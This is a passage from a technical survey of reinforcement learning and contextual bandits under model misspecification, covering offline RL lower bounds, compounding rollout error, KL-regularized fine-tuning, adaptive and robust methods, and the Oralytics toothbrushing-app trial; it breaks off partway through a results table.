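In offline reinforcement learning, the learner works from data generated by someone else's decisions and cannot try actions itself. If the data cover all states well, value iteration still loses only an amount proportional to B. But medical records mostly describe reasonable treatments, and driving data contain few serious accidents, so such data cover some states poorly. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require only that the learner do about as well as any policy that the data cover. Their algorithm's loss is of order √B + 1/√n for n observations, multiplied by factors that depend on the coverage, the features and the number of steps.

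Because the loss scales with √B, it is much larger than B when B is small. If B is 0.0001, √B is 0.01, a hundred times as large, and halving the loss requires cutting B to a quarter of its value. Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can improve this scaling, even with two steps, two features and four actions.

A simplified version of their example shows why. At the second step, the learner chooses between actions with features (1, 1 − B/2) and (−1, 1 + B/2), or between the same two with the small ±B/2 terms swapped. It can tell from the data that the second feature has weight 1, but not whether the first has weight 1 or −1. A policy that picks at random has average features (0, 1), so it earns 1 on average whichever weight is correct. A learner that relies only on the second feature always takes the action with the extra B/2, and earns almost nothing if the first feature's weight has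 the wrong sign.

Random choice solves this version, so the full proof adds a series of states in which the difference in the known feature grows in increments of order B until it reaches order √B. The learner has to ignore the difference where it is smallest, but ignoring it where it is largest loses about √B. Neighbouring states in the series are too similar for the learner to treat them very differently without risking the large loss again, so it has to lose about √B somewhere. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm makes this compromise by adding random noise proportional to √B to its weights before it picks an action.

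An online learner could avoid this loss by trying one action and observing the reward, so the lower bound measures what an offline learner loses because it cannot experiment. The bound compares the offline learner with a suboptimal policy that the data cover. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the square root is still necessary when the data cover the optimal policy.

### When few features matter

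In bandits, Dong and Yang found that sparsity can remove the factor √d. In *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, Du, Yang and Wang (2025) extend this to multi-step problems. They assume only that the optimal values at each step are within ε of a linear function with s relevant features, and that total reward lies between 0 and 1.

The obvious method is to solve each step as a bandit problem, working backward from the last. This requires accurate estimates for every action at each step. Du and colleagues prove that a bandit learner that guarantees errors below 2ε for all actions has to try at least 90% of them. If the error doubles at each step, an ε of 0.01 grows to about 10 over ten steps, while the highest possible reward is 1.

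Their algorithm avoids the doubling by keeping a separate list of candidate weights for each step. In each iteration, it selects the most optimistic candidate for each step, collects data with the resulting policy, and discards selected candidates whose predictions are inconsistent with what follows. Apart from statistical error, it loses at most 2Hε, or 0.2 in the same example.

With d = 50 features, s = 2 of them relevant, ten steps and a precision of 0.01, the bound on the number of samples needed for this guarantee is about 500 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the bound is polynomial in d when s is fixed. The hard problems of Wang and colleagues do not contradict this, because their weight vectors generally involve many features.

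A loss of order Hε is also close to the best possible. Suppose that at each step one of two actions gives a reward of ε, the other gives nothing, and both have the same features. A model that predicts the lower of the two values for both actions is never off by more than ε, but it can't be used to tell which action is better. A learner without data can only guess, so it loses about Hε/2. Du and colleagues hide the rewards deeper in a tree of choices and show that reducing the loss to Hε/C then takes a number of samples exponential in C.

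### Errors in rarely visited states

These bounds use the largest error anywhere, including in states that the learner may never enter. In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang (2023) instead use a locally bounded error, which is averaged over the states and actions that a policy visits. The limit has to hold for every policy and for the average of each of the error's first four powers.

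Suppose a model is exact except in a few states, where it is off by 1, and no policy spends more than one step in 10,000 in those states. The worst-case level is 1. The average error is only 0.0001, but the local level is the fourth root of the error's average fourth power. That average is also 0.0001, so the local level is 0.1, a tenth of the worst-case level.

Earlier work showed that methods which adjust the policy directly tolerate local errors, but they need more data because they must evaluate each new policy afresh. Li and Yang prove similar robustness for two other kinds of learner. One fits a value function, and its regret floor per episode is of order √(dH³) times the local level, where d now measures the complexity of the model class. The other fits a model of the transitions and plans with it, and its floor is of order H√d times the local level. The two levels measure different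 errors, so the smaller factor does not mean that learning a transition model is better.

### Compounding error in simulated rollouts

A learner with a transition model can plan by simulating a rollout, a sequence of predicted states in which each prediction is the input to the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the resulting error when transitions are deterministic. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and let L be the most by which the true dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. The error after k + 1 steps is at most ε, the new error, plus L times the error after k steps. After k steps it is therefore at most

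ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

| Author's own calculation, ε = 0.01 | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| L = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore be ample for a system that settles down, such as a damped pendulum, but useless for one that amplifies small disturbances. Discounting helps only to a degree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a related bound on the error in values, which is finite only if γ times the learned model's stretching factor is below 1. For γ = 0.9, the stretching factor must be below about 1.11.

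The standard result for random transitions is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Its bound on the value error grows with the square of the effective horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tighter bound, which grows more slowly than the transition error.

The growth is slower because each simulated path has only one first departure from the real path. If the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, the real and simulated paths can coincide for t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, adding up the errors at each step gives a bound of 495, nearly five times the highest possible value. By the author's calculation, counting only the first departure gives 83. That is still most of the highest possible value,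 so the better bound does not guarantee that long rollouts are safe.

Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and the model may be overestimating the return of those actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation and warns that it can increase with the amount of planning. A model's one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well planning with it will work. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Lambert and colleagues found in 2020 that the correlation between a model's likelihood and the reward obtained by using it was as low as 0.07 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They could also alter a model so that its likelihood stayed the same while the reward halved.

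For this reason, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives little weight to evidence that a model reproduces how a scene looks, unless researchers also test how its predictions respond to actions and what choices those predictions lead to. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) calls accumulated model error a key bottleneck. Its method estimates this error during each rollout and ends the rollout when the error becomes too large.

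### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning usually penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. The prompt is the context x, the response is the action a, and the original model is the reference policy π₀. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analyse a learner that maximises

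average reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's policy π from the reference. A large η means a weak penalty. The best policy has a simple form: it multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If π₀ is uniform, this is Boltzmann exploration with temperature 1/η.

Regret is how far the learner's policy falls short of the optimal policy on this penalised objective. A learner with zero regret can therefore still give bad responses. Suppose a good response has reward 1, a bad one has reward 0, and the original model gives the good one 1% of the time. The optimal policy gives the good response 2.7% of the time when η = 1 and 99.6% of the time when η = 10.

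Under this objective, a misspecified reward model causes a loss proportional to the square of its error. Let R be the true reward and R + Δ the learner's best fit, with |Δ| never above ε. Let π(λ) be the best policy for the reward R + λΔ, so that λ = 0 gives the optimal policy and λ = 1 the learner's. The regret of π(λ) is exactly its divergence from the optimal policy, divided by η. Differentiating this expression gives

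rate of change of regret = η × λ × (variance of Δ under π(λ)).

The rate is zero at λ = 0, because small changes around a maximum have no first-order effect. The variance is at most ε², since Δ lies between −ε and ε. Adding up the changes from λ = 0 to λ = 1 gives a regret of at most ηε²/2 per round. An error that is the same for every response causes no regret, because its variance is zero.

A learner without the penalty chooses the response with the highest predicted reward. Even a very small error can change that choice completely, so the learner can lose up to 2ε. With the penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss per unit of shifted probability is also proportional to ε, so the total loss is proportional to ε².

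For ε = 0.1, the loss without the penalty is at most 0.2 per round. The squared bound is 0.005 for η = 1 and 0.05 for η = 10, but it reaches 0.2 at η = 40. The limit of 2ε also holds for the penalised objective, so the squared bound is an improvement only if ηε is below 4. With a weaker penalty, the policy comes close to always choosing the action with the highest prediction, and the squared bound is no tighter than 2ε.

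The learner in Hong and colleagues' analysis must also estimate the rewards, using regression with an exploration bonus. Its regret over T rounds includes a learning term, which grows only logarithmically with T if the complexity of the model class stays fixed, and a misspecification term of order ηTε². For episodes of H steps, the misspecification term becomes ηH³Tε², where ε is now the error in fitting the penalised Bellman backup. The spread of errors between steps contributes a factor of H², and adding them up contributes another H. With η = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this term is 0.1 per episode for 10 steps. For 100 steps it is 100, the highest total reward possible, so the bound guarantees nothing at that horizon even though the error is squared.

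The theorems give only upper limits, and the main algorithms need to know ε. The theorems also assume that the error is bounded for every prompt and response and that the reward noise has light tails. Hong and colleagues point to studies suggesting that the penalty may fail to protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few responses are enormously overrated. Their "true" reward is whatever process supplies the training rewards, so if that is a reward model fitted to human ratings, low regret means that the learner scores well under the reward model, whether or not the raters would agree with those scores.

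## Methods that allow for a wrong model

Many of the guarantees described so far require the learner to know the misspecification level ε. LinUCB needs it to enlarge its exploration bonus, and SquareCB needs it to set γ. Outside a simulator, ε is unknown and hard to estimate, because it depends on the true mean rewards of every action, including those the learner rarely takes. Some methods adapt to an unknown ε. Others model only what the decision needs, learn more slowly, or plan for the worst case.

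Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, give a small problem that can be used to compare these methods. The context x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always has a mean reward of 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 when x is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise, earning 0.75 per round on average. The learner fits a straight line to each action's rewards, so it cannot represent the jump in action 1's mean reward at 0.5.

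If the data on action 1 cover all contexts evenly, the best-fitting line is 1.5x − 0.25. It crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the wrong model produces the best policy. But this policy uses action 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where the reward is always 1, and a line fitted to those data is nearly flat at 1. The learner then takes action 1 everywhere and loses 0.25 per round. The new data cover all contexts evenly again, and the cycle repeats. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed such oscillations in simulations of FALCON+, which runs in epochs of doubling length. In each epoch, it fits its model to data from the previous one and chooses actions with SquareCB's formula.

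### Running learners with different guesses

Foster, Gentile, Mohri and Zimmert, in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, run several copies of a SquareCB-type learner, each tuned to a different guess at ε. The guesses are e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, and the number of copies is about log T. For 10,000 rounds there are nine copies, with guesses from 0.37 down to 0.0001. A master algorithm, itself a bandit learner whose "arms" are the copies, decides which one to follow. Each round has four steps:

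1. The master draws copy m with probability q(m).
2. The copy predicts the rewards and picks an action. A copy with a smaller guess at ε can be greedier.
3. The copy adds the observed reward to its regression with a weight proportional to 1/q(m), to make up for the rounds in which the master did not choose it.
4. The master shifts probability towards the copies that have earned more.

A copy learns only when the master chooses it. If the probability of choosing the best copy falls to 1%, the bound on that copy's learning regret rises by a factor of √100, or 10. The master's own regret bound contains a negative term that cancels this increase, but only if the master's settings match the size of the learning regret. In most model-selection problems, nobody knows that size in advance. Here it is the same for every guess of ε, because ε affects only the other part of the regret, which does not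 grow when the master chooses a copy less often.

For a linear model with d features, total regret over T rounds is of order d√T log T + ε√d T, where ε is the average misspecification level. Knowing ε would reduce regret only by constant and logarithmic factors. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* also allows an adversary to fix the sequence of contexts in advance. *Bypassing the Simulator* uses a similar conversion for reward functions that change between rounds, and Li and Yang give one for multi-step problems.

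Vial and colleagues object that a master needs a regret bound for each learner it supervises. They remove the master and connect the learners in a chain, where level l has its own data and a threshold of 2⁻ˡ. Each round starts at the first level with all the actions. If the uncertainty about some action exceeds the level's threshold, the algorithm takes the most uncertain action and stores the result at that level. Otherwise it discards the actions whose predicted rewards are below the highest by more than roughly the threshold, and passes the rest to the next level.

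A level whose threshold is below ε may discard the best action, but earlier levels have already removed the clearly inferior ones, so the mistake loses little. Such a level also explores for about 4ˡ rounds, longer than is useful, but each round loses only about 2⁻ˡ, for a total of about 2ˡ. With 10,000 rounds, seven levels are enough, and the wasted exploration loses on the order of 100. The chain closely resembles an older algorithm, SupLinUCB. Takemura and colleagues proved in 2021 that SupLinUCB adapts to an unknown ε, and Vial and colleagues designed the chain partly to explain why. Adapting increases regret when the error is small. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, SupLinUCB had nearly twice the total regret of the standard algorithm.

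### Testing for a drop in reward

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a single learner and watch for signs that its model is failing. Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, adds a test to FALCON+:

1. In each epoch, fit the reward model to data from the previous epoch and choose actions with SquareCB's formula, more greedily than before.
2. At the end of the epoch, calculate a lower confidence limit for the average reward of the policy it used. Remember the policy with the highest limit so far.
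3. At intervals, compare the total reward since the start with a predicted minimum. This is the highest limit times the number of rounds, minus the largest regret that a well-specified learner should have had by then, minus an allowance for noise.
4. If the total is below this minimum, return to the remembered policy and use it from then on.

A well-specified learner would very rarely fail this test, so a failure is evidence that the model is wrong. In the step problem, average reward drops from 0.75 to 0.5 in a bad epoch. Over 50 simulated runs, Safe-FALCON detected the misspecification some time after the twelfth epoch, which ended around round 8,000. Its regret did not rise again afterwards, whereas FALCON+'s did.

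The allowances in the theory are generous. With two actions and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a version of the test that looks at one epoch at a time tolerates a drop of 0.25 until the previous epoch has at least 40,000 rounds, by the author's calculation. Safe-FALCON also stops learning after a failed test, so it keeps any faults in the remembered policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest continued experimentation after the switch for future work.

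The test can miss errors on actions that the learner seldom tries. Suppose there are ten actions and γ is 220. The learner predicts a reward of 0.5 for its top-ranked action and 0.2 for another that always gives 1. SquareCB's formula tries the second action in 1.3% of rounds, so the error raises average reward by only about 0.01 above the prediction. Safe-FALCON would never react to this error because it only checks whether rewards fall below the prediction. A two-sided test would need about 9,000 rounds to detect a difference this small if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. A separate test for this action would need only about three trials, or 230 rounds, because three successes in a row would have a probability of 0.8% if the true rate were 0.2. But separate tests for every action and context need far more data overall and raise more false alarms.

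Guo and Xu's two-context example is even harder. The learner's predictions are exactly right for every choice it makes, and its reward never drops, but it does no better than choosing at random. Revealing the error would require both forced exploration and a test of each action in each context.

Safe-FALCON's guarantee allows for undetected faults, which are part of its regret floor. The floor is of order ε√K, where K is the number of actions and ε is an average error. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that some problems force a loss of this order on any learner whose choices depend on the context only through models in its class. Such learners include greedy learners, ε-greedy learners and Thompson sampling. For them, a better test could reduce the loss in many problems but could not improve the worst case.

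### Modelling only the difference between actions

To choose well, a learner only needs to know how the rewards of its actions differ, so it can ignore anything that adds the same amount to all of them. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to phone apps that encourage walking. How much a person walks without a prompt depends on work, weather and mood in ways that no simple model captures, but the extra walking that a prompt causes may be much simpler. The paper therefore allows the baseline, which is the reward for doing nothing, to be any function of the context, and allows that function to change abruptly over time. Only the effect of a prompt has to be linear.

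The learner never observes a prompt's effect directly, because it sees either the day with the prompt or the day without it. It does know the probability π with which it sent the prompt. Greenewald and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 − π if the learner sent the prompt and by −π if it did not. On average, the result is

π(1 − π) × (reward with prompt − reward without prompt).

Suppose a person walks 3,000 steps on a Tuesday and 8,000 on a Saturday, a prompt adds 200 steps, and π is 0.4 on both days.

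| Author's own example | Tuesday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sent: 0.6 × steps | 1,920 | 4,920 |
| No prompt: −0.4 × steps | −1,200 | −3,200 |
| Average, with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 48 | 48 |
| Average divided by 0.4 × 0.6 | 200 | 200 |

The baseline cancels even though the learner does not model it. A simple comparison of average steps with and without a prompt can be badly wrong in the same situation. If the app sent prompts on 80% of Saturdays and 20% of Tuesdays, the average would be 7,200 steps with a prompt and 4,000 without, an apparent effect of 3,200.

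The baseline cancels only on average. A single Tuesday gives an estimate of either 8,000 or −5,000, so the learner would need about 4,000 such days to reduce the standard error to 100 steps. If the learner first subtracts a rough forecast of the baseline, 2,900, from Tuesday's steps, about 20 days are enough. A wrong forecast doesn't bias the result, as long as the learner makes the forecast before drawing the action.

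Greenewald and colleagues combine this estimate with Thompson sampling. The learner draws weights from its posterior, picks the best prompt under them, and sends that prompt with a probability between two fixed limits. Regret, measured against the best policy that respects the same limits, is of order d²√T, where d counts only the features in the model of the effect. If the upper limit is 80%, a person for whom prompts always work still misses a fifth of them, and this loss does not count as regret. The limits cannot be 0 and 1, because the method learns nothing from a choice it makes with certainty. Greenewald and colleagues also consider limits desirable because people may stop noticing prompts that arrive too predictably.

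Action-centring also stops the oscillation in the step problem. The regression weights each round by π(1 − π). With limits of 10% and 90%, this weight is 0.09 whichever action the learner prefers, so a settled policy no longer distorts the mix of contexts. The best linear fit to the difference between the two actions is 1.5x − 0.75, which is zero at x = 0.5. The policy therefore stays correct, and the learner loses only 0.05 per round, from forced exploration.

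Kim, Kim and Oh (2025), in *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits*, study many actions with fixed features. The reward is

xᵀθ + ν + noise,

where an adversary may choose the shift ν in each round, as long as it does so before the learner draws its action. The learner subtracts from the chosen action's features the average features under its own choice probabilities. What remains is zero on average, so its product with ν is also zero on average, and an ordinary regression on these centred features recovers θ. Kim and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the regression is accurate for every action, and eliminate poor actions in phases. Their regret is of order √(dT log K), where earlier bounds for this problem were of order d√T or worse. It matches the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits, so an arbitrary baseline adds at most constant and logarithmic factors to the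 regret.

*Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) studies how to find the best action rather than how to keep regret low along the way. One of its examples is a set of jokes rated by different people. Some people rate every joke highly, and the shift accounts for this habit while θ describes the jokes. In *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2022) drop the assumption of linear differences. Their learner can estimate differences with any method for estimating treatment effects. They found this more data-efficient and more tolerant of misspecification than estimating the rewards themselves.

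If the difference in reward between actions is nonlinear, the learner is misspecified again. In Guo and Xu's example the difference is a constant 5/12, and a model of the effect without an intercept still picks the worse action in one of the two contexts. Action-centring also doesn't help with the wide random networks in the earlier worked example, because the only part of the reward common to all actions there is a constant, which the calculated linear shares already exclude. The method helps when the complexity lies in the context, as it may in health apps, rather than in how the actions differ.

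### Learning more slowly

A Bayesian learner's posterior narrows at the correct rate only if its model is right. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that learning can go badly wrong even when the mean output is exactly linear in the inputs. In its example, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On tails, the inputs are random and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, all inputs and the output are exactly zero. The learner considers linear models with up to 50 inputs, and its only error is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

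Although the heads points lie exactly on the true function, the posterior moved towards models with far too many inputs, which predicted poorly. The learner recovered with enough data, but this took much longer when the models could have up to 100 inputs. This suggests that it would never recover with no limit on the number of inputs, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this. When they gave all points the same noise variance, the standard posterior did very well.

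The failure occurs because Bayes' rule favors models whose average assigns high probability to the data. At the heads points, the inputs are zero, so models with different weights predict nearly the same value. Elsewhere their predictions differ. The averaged prediction is therefore narrow where there is no noise and wide where there is noise, which no single model in the class can achieve. Many overfitted models remain in the posterior because their disagreement imitates this variation in the noise, which the individual models leave out.

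Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. With η = 0.4, 100 observations count as much as 40 normally would. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data:

1. List candidate values, for example 25 values from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and calculate the posterior from the points seen so far.
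3. Calculate the average log loss on the next point of a single model drawn at random from this posterior.
4. Add up these losses and choose the η with the smallest total.

The third step distinguishes SafeBayes from ordinary Bayesian model selection, which scores the averaged prediction. Suppose two equally probable models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the next outcome. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average loss of the two models, which SafeBayes uses, is 1.20. If both models predicted 0.5, both scores would be 0.69. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior whose models disagree. Its score is also more relevant to Thompson sampling, which acts on a single drawn model.

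SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes in the experiments with the wrong noise model, and only slightly worse in the main experiments with the right one. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods failed. Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. Unequal noise is common in bandits, since a reward of 0 or 1 has variance 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. However, the existing theorem for SafeBayes assumes independent data from a fixed source, and a learner that chooses its own actions does not have such data. The theorem also requires that the probabilities any two models give to an outcome differ by at most a fixed factor.

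Later work questions how much η matters. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that η has almost no effect on predictions in moderate to large samples. This result applies to samples large enough for the posterior to concentrate, while the failures that Grünwald and van Ommen found occur before that point. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) concludes from the 2024 result that predictive performance in large samples cannot reveal the right η. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that one recently proposed check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard Gaussian linear model at any sample size.

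In a bandit, the learning rate η matters even when predictions do not depend on it, because Thompson sampling explores more when the posterior is wider. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, show that a learning rate below 1 is equivalent to the posterior widening that theorists had long used to prove regret bounds. They set η in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 50 features, this widens the posterior by a factor of about 7. Regret is then of order d^(3/2)√T, up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that this choice of η cannot do better. Their analysis assumes a correct model, so it shows how slow learning affects regret in that case but not how it helps under misspecification.

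In the earlier examples with two wrong models, slow learning with a rate of η multiplies every change in the log-odds by η. In the self-defeating example, the changes must still balance, so the learner still takes the worse action in 47% of rounds. In the self-confirming example, the learner locks in to one of the two models, and slow learning makes which one depend less on luck and more on the prior.

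| Author's own calculation: chance of locking in to the worse action | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of model A: 50% | 25% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Prior probability of model A: 80% | 57% | 59% | 72% |

Model A ranks the worse action first, and the evidence favours it on average once its probability exceeds about 75%. Slow learning almost always leads to the better action from an even prior, but it makes the worse action more likely when the prior on Model A is 80%. It also doesn't stop the oscillation in the step problem, because with plenty of data the fitted line is nearly the same for every learning rate η.

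### Planning for the worst case

A learner can also admit that none of its models is exactly right and plan for a whole set of possibilities. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over next states, and the planner assumes the worst one:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of the average V(s′) under P].

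If the true distributions lie in these sets, the policy earns at least V(s) on average. The guarantee holds even if the true distribution changes from one visit to the next, so that no single fixed model describes it.

In the earlier three-state example, continuing from state 1 is worth 8.1 and stopping is worth 7.7. Suppose the move from state 2 to state 3 has up to a 10% chance of failing, and a failure ends the episode with no reward. The worst-case value of continuing is then 7.29, so the robust planner stops. Compared with continuing, stopping gains 0.41 if the true chance of failure is 10% and loses 0.4 if it is zero.

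The usual objection to worst-case planners is that they are too cautious, especially on long problems. Suppose a route has 50 steps, each with a failure probability of up to 1%. The planner assumes the worst at every step, so it calculates about a 60% chance of completing the route. If the designer knows that at most one step is faulty, the chance is at least 99%. But the designer cannot express this knowledge using a separate uncertainty set for each state, and sets that link the states generally make planning much harder.

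Choosing the sets in advance also leaves out learning. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each hypothesis assigns to every action a set of possible outcome distributions, and the learner has to find out which hypothesis holds. In each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the chosen action's set. An action's value is its average reward under the worst distribution in its set, and regret is measured against the highest such value. Ordinary bandits are the special case where every set contains a single distribution.

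For example, suppose the success rate of action A alternates between 65% and 85% for reasons the learner cannot observe, while action B always succeeds 70% of the time. No model with one fixed success rate for A is right in every round, but the hypothesis that A's rate lies between 60% and 90% is. Under this hypothesis, A is guaranteed to earn only 0.6 per round on average and B 0.7, so a learner with vanishing regret must earn at least 0.7 per round in the long run. It can do this by always choosing B, but it then earns 0.05 less per round than it would from A, which averages 0.75. Narrowing the hypothesis to rates between 65% and 85% would not change the choice, because A's worst case would still be below 0.7.

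*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory beyond bandits. Its central quantity, a decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward the learner could be missing under hypotheses that its own choices would hardly help it tell apart from its current estimate. If the coefficient is small, the learner either can already act well or will soon learn that its estimate is wrong.

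Sets of distributions can represent the misspecified linear models of the earlier sections. A hypothesis then consists of weights θ together with every reward function within ε of the linear one. The worst-case value of an action is its linear prediction minus ε. Since this subtracts the same amount from every action, worst-case planning makes the same choice as trusting the linear model. Learning does not become easier either, because the needle-in-a-haystack problems also satisfy these hypotheses, and the learner still has to find the needle.

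Caution affects the choice only when the learner is less sure about some actions than others. In the step problem, suppose the learner knows that action 2's reward is 0.5. Any line misses the step in action 1's reward by at least 0.5, so the error allowance ε must be at least 0.5. The steepest line within that distance is 2x − 0.5. Action 1's guaranteed reward is then only 2x − 1, which exceeds 0.5 when x is above 0.75. A worst-case planner therefore uses action 1 in at most a quarter of rounds instead of half, and loses at least 0.125 per round. Choosing by the best-fitting line, with no allowance for error, would have lost nothing.

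### The missing comparison

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare all these methods on the same misspecified problems. Dai and colleagues varied the degree of misspecification and the noise, but only for Thompson sampling. The simulations of Safe-FALCON compare it with the algorithm it modifies.

The step problem is too narrow to rank the methods. Action-centring does well there because a straight line happens to cross zero at the same point as the true difference between the actions. If action 1 gave a reward of 1 only when x lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the best line for the difference would be flat at zero, and action-centring would do no better than guessing. A neural bandit with new actions in every round would mainly test how the methods handle errors in the shape of the reward function. A fair comparison would also need shifting baselines, which favour action-centring, unequal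 noise, which favours slow learning, and rewards that an adversary controls within known limits, which favour worst-case planning.

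## From simulation to deployed systems

Designers often choose a learner by testing it in a simulator, which is also a model of the people or machines the learner will interact with. This model can be misspecified too. If the simulator and the learner share a wrong assumption, the learner will look well-specified in every test and fail only after deployment.

### The argument from simulated to real performance

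Written out in full, the argument for deploying learner A instead of learner B runs as follows:

1. A earns more reward than B in the simulator.
2. A would still earn more if the simulator's arbitrary settings were different.
3. The real environment resembles the simulated ones in whatever determines which learner is better.
4. The deployed learner gets the same information as the simulated one, at the same times.
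5. The simulated reward measures what the designers want.
6. So A will do better than B in deployment.

Running more simulations can settle the first premise to any precision. Osband and colleagues tested the second for neural learners. They took learners tuned for worlds with 50 ReLU units per layer and scored them, without retuning, in worlds with other activation functions and network widths. They then calculated the correlation between scores in different worlds. For regret and joint predictions, the correlations were very high across a wide range of worlds. For marginal predictions, they could be negative when two worlds differed too much, since the learners' marginal losses were nearly tied and small changes could reorder them.

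These tests provide almost no evidence for or against the premise about resemblance. Every world and every learner was a random neural network. None of the worlds had missing features, drifting rewards or actions that affect later contexts. A ranking that holds when the activation function changes might not hold in a deployed system where people stop noticing messages after the tenth one.

### Why health trials use simple models

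Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, observe that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mostly where the learner can practise extensively and the environment changes little. Their example is a program that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in the game where it later competed, so the simulator and the real environment were the same. An app that tries to change people's habits has no such simulator. It interacts with each person only a few times a day, and anyone who finds it annoying can delete it.

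Oralytics is an app linked to an electric toothbrush. Twice a day, its learning algorithm decides whether to send a message that encourages the user to brush. Each participant in its trial stayed for 70 days, so the algorithm made only 140 decisions per person.

The outcomes are also very noisy. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of 31 people in which 53% of the possible brushing sessions did not take place. Brushing quality, measured as time spent brushing minus time spent pressing too hard, averaged 63 seconds with a standard deviation of 75. If one person's brushing varied this much, comparing 70 sessions with a message to 70 without would estimate the message's effect with a standard error of about 13 seconds (this report's calculation). That is too imprecise to detect an effect of a few seconds.

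In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the design team explained why it chose a contextual bandit over a Markov decision process. A Markov decision process can model how a message today may affect someone's response tomorrow, but estimates of these delayed effects from so little data would be very inaccurate. In the deployed version, the reward includes a penalty for messages that are likely to make later ones less effective, which partly makes up for not modelling delayed effects.

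The team also could not change the algorithm during the trial without jeopardising the trial's validity. The algorithm could not use the morning's brushing to make the evening's decision, because the data arrived only if the user had opened the app. To allow later analysis of the data, the team kept the probability of sending a message between 0.35 and 0.75. A linear model with action-centring suited these restrictions because it has an exact posterior, and its estimate of a message's effect stays unbiased even if its model of ordinary brushing is wrong.

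### Four simulated worlds

The data available in 2022 came from 32 people who had received no messages. The team could fit a model of ordinary brushing to these data but had to invent the effect of a message. Experts in oral and behavioural health helped choose plausible effect sizes, on the assumption that a message matters no more than ordinary influences such as the time of day.

The team tried several ways to model ordinary brushing. A single model for everyone produced simulated people who were too much alike. Giving each person a separate model of the same type matched some people but made others' brushing too regular. The team then fitted three types of model to each person and kept the one with the smallest error. All three types were nonlinear, with one part for whether the person brushes and another for how long, so they differed from the linear learner by design.

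The team built four worlds from these models. Brushing habits either stayed the same or changed over the study, and the effect of messages was either the same for everyone or varied between users. The team compared the linear learner with a zero-inflated Poisson learner, which also models whether people brush separately from how long they brush. Each learner either shared one model among all 72 simulated users or kept a separate model for each user. Sharing a model within groups of four gave results in between.

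| Average seconds of brushing, from Trella and colleagues (2022) | Stable habits, equal effects | Changing habits, equal effects | Stable habits, varied effects | Changing habits, varied effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared model | 109.0 | 111.2 | 101.3 | 104.0 |
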